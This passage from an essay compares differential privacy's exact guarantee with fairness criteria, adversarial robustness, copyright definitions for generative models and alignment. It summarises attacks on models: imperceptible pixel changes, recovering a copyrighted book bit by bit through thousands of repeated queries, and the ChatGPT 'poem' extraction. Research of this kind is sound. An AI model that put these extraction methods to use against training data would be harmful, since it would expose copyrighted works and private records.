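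Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that are probabilities. They considered three conditions. Calibration means that among people in either group with a score of 30%, about 30% reoffend. The other two conditions require people who reoffend to have the same average score in both groups, and people who don't reoffend to have the same average score in both groups. Call these averages y and x. Calibration makes a group's overall average score equal to p, so

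(1 − p)x + py = p, which gives x/(1 − y) = p/(1 − p).

If x and y are the same for both groups, p must be the same too. The only exception is a perfect score, with x = 0 and y = 1. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that if the three conditions hold only approximately, the data must still be close to one of these two cases.

Exact definitions therefore made clear that each side of the COMPAS argument had a different idea of fairness, but they did not settle the argument. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". Differential privacy has variants too, but most of those that trainers use can be converted into ε and δ, so choosing between them rarely means choosing between rival ideas of privacy. A field can still adopt one fairness criterion by agreeing to put it first, as educational and psychological testing did with calibration, which is among its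 accepted standards. But a regulator who wants a general guarantee has nothing comparable to ask for. Szyller points out that the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to pass a conformity assessment, which risks becoming a box-ticking exercise without formal guarantees.

### Robustness against the wrong attacker

Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that changing a photograph too slightly for people to notice can make an image classifier mislabel it. Researchers then defined the problem exactly, as a game. An attacker receives a random photograph and may change its pixels by up to a fixed total amount, and a defender tries to keep the classification right. Because this definition covers every change within the limit, it has the worst-case form that alignment researchers want.

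Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found these rules in well over fifty papers, many of which claimed to improve security. They looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need an invisible change, and found no compelling example. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over or cover it with a bag. People who illegally stream a boxing match crop the picture or film a television screen, because their viewers don't mind. Spammers and malware writers do not start from a random example.

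The limit on pixel changes is also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a picture of thin black and white stripes by one pixel can reverse the colour of every pixel, though hardly anyone would notice. Researchers also often overestimated their defences. They usually tested them with attacks that only approximated the worst change, and other researchers later showed that 18 proposed defences were weaker than reported. The standard score was the share of sampled photographs that the model still classified correctly under attack, which Gilmer and colleagues call "an expectation over the data distribution, not a worst case guarantee".

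Differential privacy also allows for attackers who know unrealistically much, but this only requires extra noise. The attacker in the pixel game can make only small changes, while many real attackers can make large ones, so even a perfect proof would not stop them. As of 2026, according to Szyller, the regions in which researchers can certify that a complex model is robust are still tiny and do not cover rotations or shifts in colour. An alignment guarantee that covered only the inputs researchers had thought of would have the same weakness.

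### Copyright and a borrowed definition

Copyright shows what happens when researchers carry the approach of differential privacy into another field. In US law, a copyright holder must show that the defendant had access to the work and that the copy is substantially similar to it. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, therefore compare a model p with "safe" models that had no access. In the strictest form of their definition, p is k-near access-free if, for every prompt x, every copyrighted work C and every answer y,

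p(y | x) ≤ 2^k · safe_C(y | x),

where safe_C is a model trained without C. A model that never saw a novel would reproduce it only by extraordinary luck, so for small k the model p would need nearly as much luck.

The method needs no noise. The trainer splits the data in two so that each copyrighted work is in only one half, and trains a model on each half. For every possible answer, the combined model takes the smaller of the two models' probabilities, then divides by a constant Z so that the results add up to 1. For any copyrighted work, one of the two models never saw it, and the combined model's probability of reproducing the work is at most that model's probability divided by Z. If Z is 1/2, then k = 1.

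Vyas and colleagues explain that copyright protection requires less than privacy, because a few bits of information about a patient can reveal a diagnosis, while copying a few bits of a novel does not infringe its copyright. Their definition also restricts only the model's outputs, so the parameters could contain the entire training set.

Cohen (2025) proves in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* that such a model can still copy its training data word for word. One construction relies on the constant Z. Suppose each of the two models stores its training works under short descriptions of their ideas, which copyright does not protect. A user asks for rhyming advice about going out into the world and being in charge of one's own life. One model returns Dr. Seuss's *Oh, the Places You'll Go!* with certainty, and the other gives that exact text a tiny probability. For every other text, the smaller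 of the two probabilities is zero, so after division by Z the combined model returns the book every time. The theorem still holds, but Z is so small that k is enormous for this prompt.

Cohen's other construction keeps k small for all prompts and exploits repetition. Suppose k = 0.1 and the safe model answers every yes-or-no question by tossing a coin. A model can then answer "Is the next bit of the book a 1?" correctly 53.6% of the time and still be near access-free. If a user asks 5,000 times, the majority answer is right with a probability above 99.999%, and the user can recover the whole book by repeating this for each bit. Near access-freeness has no composition rule that prevents this, and k-anonymity failed to protect patients who visited two hospitals for the same reason.

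Cohen's replacement is based on the clean room, in which engineers rebuild a product from a description without seeing the original. He calls a user β-blameless if the user, working with a model trained without a given work, would copy that work or anything else missing from the training data with probability at most β. He proves that differentially private training protects such users if no copyrighted work has influenced more than one item in the training data. With N copyrighted works in the data and a negligible δ, the probability that such a user copies any of them is at most about e^ε·N·β.

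At ε = 1 and with 20,000 works, a user who accepts a 10% risk needs a β of about two in a million. Cohen conjectures that a conscientious user could manage that, but admits nobody can check it. He thinks it is feasible but expensive to prepare tens of thousands of suitable items, and hopeless to prepare enough to pretrain a large model.

Cohen's proof leaves the definition of "substantially similar" to the courts. It still works because differential privacy's guarantee applies to every set of outputs, including whichever texts a court would find too similar. This weakens the claim that alignment is stuck because "unacceptable" has no definition. A proof can work with an undefined term if it compares the real model with an alternative that almost certainly avoids the harm and is nearly as useful. For copyright, that alternative is a model trained without the book in question, but nobody has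 found one for a general-purpose AI.

Legal scholars dispute whether the comparison fits the law. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that it is no defence to say you would have copied the work from somewhere else. Others object that copyright cannot be reduced to privacy. Cohen agrees, and he wants conditions sufficient to prevent copying, even if they are stricter than the law.

### Law, scandal, cost and difficulty

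Differential privacy has essentially the same definition in keyboard models, census tables and language-model pretraining, so the definition can't explain why organisations have adopted it for some of these and not for others. Organisations have also adopted protections without a comparable guarantee. The Census Bureau relied on swapping for three censuses, and Harvard and MIT released student records under k-anonymity with guidance from their lawyers.

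A legal duty partly explains why the Census Bureau adopted differential privacy. Title 13 made the Bureau take reconstruction attacks on its tables seriously, but the same law was in force when it used suppression and swapping. Salil Vadhan told Talking Points Memo, in *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss*, that suppression and coarsening "can often be reverse engineered and undone", and that this was much of the motivation for research on differential privacy. The law gave the Bureau a reason to look for a better method, and with differential privacy it could calculate the strength of the protection. Google and Apple adopted differential privacy without a comparable duty.

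Scandals seem to explain less, since there was a long gap between the Netflix attack and the first deployments. The "poem" attack on ChatGPT was the kind of embarrassment that private training is meant to prevent, yet there is still no public evidence that any leading chatbot was pretrained with differential privacy. A scandal may create demand for a remedy, but companies can choose a cheaper one, such as filtering the model's answers.

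The effort of using differential privacy and the accuracy lost to it fit the pattern of adoption much better than the difference in definitions does. DP-SGD adds clipping and noise to a training algorithm that was already standard, and free software does both, which helps to explain why researchers took it up so readily. The loss of accuracy varies greatly. In the ImageNet results that Tramèr and colleagues list, it is severe without web pretraining and nearly disappears with it. Companies have mostly used differential privacy where the noise is spread over millions of users or where most of the learning had already happened in pretraining.

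The same reasoning applies to alignment methods. Developers adopted filters and adversarial testing without any theorem because these methods were practical to use and reduced visible failures. They could do this without a definition, but they could not say how much protection the methods give against an attack that nobody has tried.

The remaining explanation, that privacy was the easier problem, is the strongest. Eliminating disclosure in Dalenius's sense is impossible for useful statistics, and differential privacy succeeded by offering a weaker guarantee. That guarantee was acceptable because much of what people fear from a database does come from their own records, and it was achievable because a statistic about a million people barely depends on any one of them. An AI system's useful and dangerous abilities are harder to separate. The ability to find flaws in software, for example,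 can be used to repair them or to break in.

Differential privacy has an exact definition partly because privacy was the easier problem, but the definition also helped in its own right. Because everyone agreed on what ε meant, better accounting could lower the ε proven for a training run without changing the model, and auditors could show that a published method fell short of its claim. No comparable progress is possible on a promise that a model is "aligned", because two laboratories may mean different things by the word.

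The age of each field may also explain some of the difference in adoption. About three decades passed between Dalenius's definition of disclosure and the 2006 paper, and another eight years passed before Google used differential privacy in Chrome. In 2018, Christiano and Dai were still debating what "aligned" should mean.

### When an exact definition captures the wrong thing

An exact definition can also direct effort towards the wrong goal. Brown, Lee and colleagues argue in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) that this has happened with language. Differential privacy protects records with clear borders, such as a row in a table, but secrets in ordinary writing have no such borders.

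In one example, Alice texts Bob about her divorce, and Bob discusses it with Charlie. Deleting all of Alice's messages leaves her secret in Bob's messages, and deleting her whole conversation with Bob leaves it in his conversation with Charlie. If the unit of privacy is one user, the guarantee for Alice covers only the messages she wrote. In a case from the emails of the energy company Enron, an employee sends his wife's social security number to colleagues to arrange insurance. She has no records of her own in the data to protect, because she doesn't work there.

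Larger units do not solve this. About 300 reporters discussed the Panama Papers, a leak of financial documents, for a year before publishing them. By the rule for groups, a guarantee of ε = 1 for each reporter becomes 300 for all of them. Whether someone may repeat a secret also depends on who is speaking to whom and under what expectations. A counsellor may tell emergency services that a client is in danger but may not tell the client's employer. Brown and colleagues conclude that no existing method can guarantee privacy for language models in this full sense, and that developers should train them only on text that people wrote for public use.

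The blogger isaacyclai makes two further objections. The first is that developers train chatbots on most of the public internet, so an attacker who wants to know whether someone's data were in the training set can already guess that they were. This objection is weak, since the bound that limits such guesses also limits how much of a record's contents anyone can extract. The second, stronger objection is that a model trained with perfect privacy could still identify who wrote anonymous posts, because it would read the posts while searching, not during training. Lermen and colleagues found in 2026 that AI agents can do this by matching profiles across sites such as Reddit and LinkedIn.

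These critics object that a convenient formula can be treated as the whole of privacy. They do not show that the theorem is false or that DP-SGD is useless. The dozens of papers on invisible pixel changes suggest that this risk is real. A premature formula for alignment could do more harm if a laboratory satisfied it and then relaxed its other precautions.

Brown and colleagues, who criticize differential privacy, can state exactly which secrets it misses because they know exactly what it covers. The alternative, an undefined promise such as "We aligned it. It won't leak," has the fault that nobody could criticize it as specifically.

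### Precision did not secure lasting use

The Commerce Department's ban of June 2026 shows that even a public agency that has adopted an exact guarantee can lose it. The order forbids a method for adding random values regardless of what has been proved about it, so a better proof or a smaller ε would not exempt the method.

Political support mattered more. According to Talking Points Memo's *Right-Wing Groups Just Got a Big Win on the Census*, the conservative groups that campaigned against the Bureau's methods believe the methods help Democrats when officials divide up seats in Congress and draw election maps. Several statisticians and economists told the site that such claims rest on misinformation. Experts disagreed about the Department's real motive. Some guessed that it was connected to a wish to ask about citizenship in the census or to leave noncitizens out when dividing up the seats.

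Even if a later administration revokes the order, the Bureau will need staff who know how to run such a system. MTPR reports that the change came soon after government job cuts had reduced the Bureau's expertise, and that people who follow the census worry about lasting damage. One anonymous employee said that calling the change "cataclysmic" would not be much of an overreaction.
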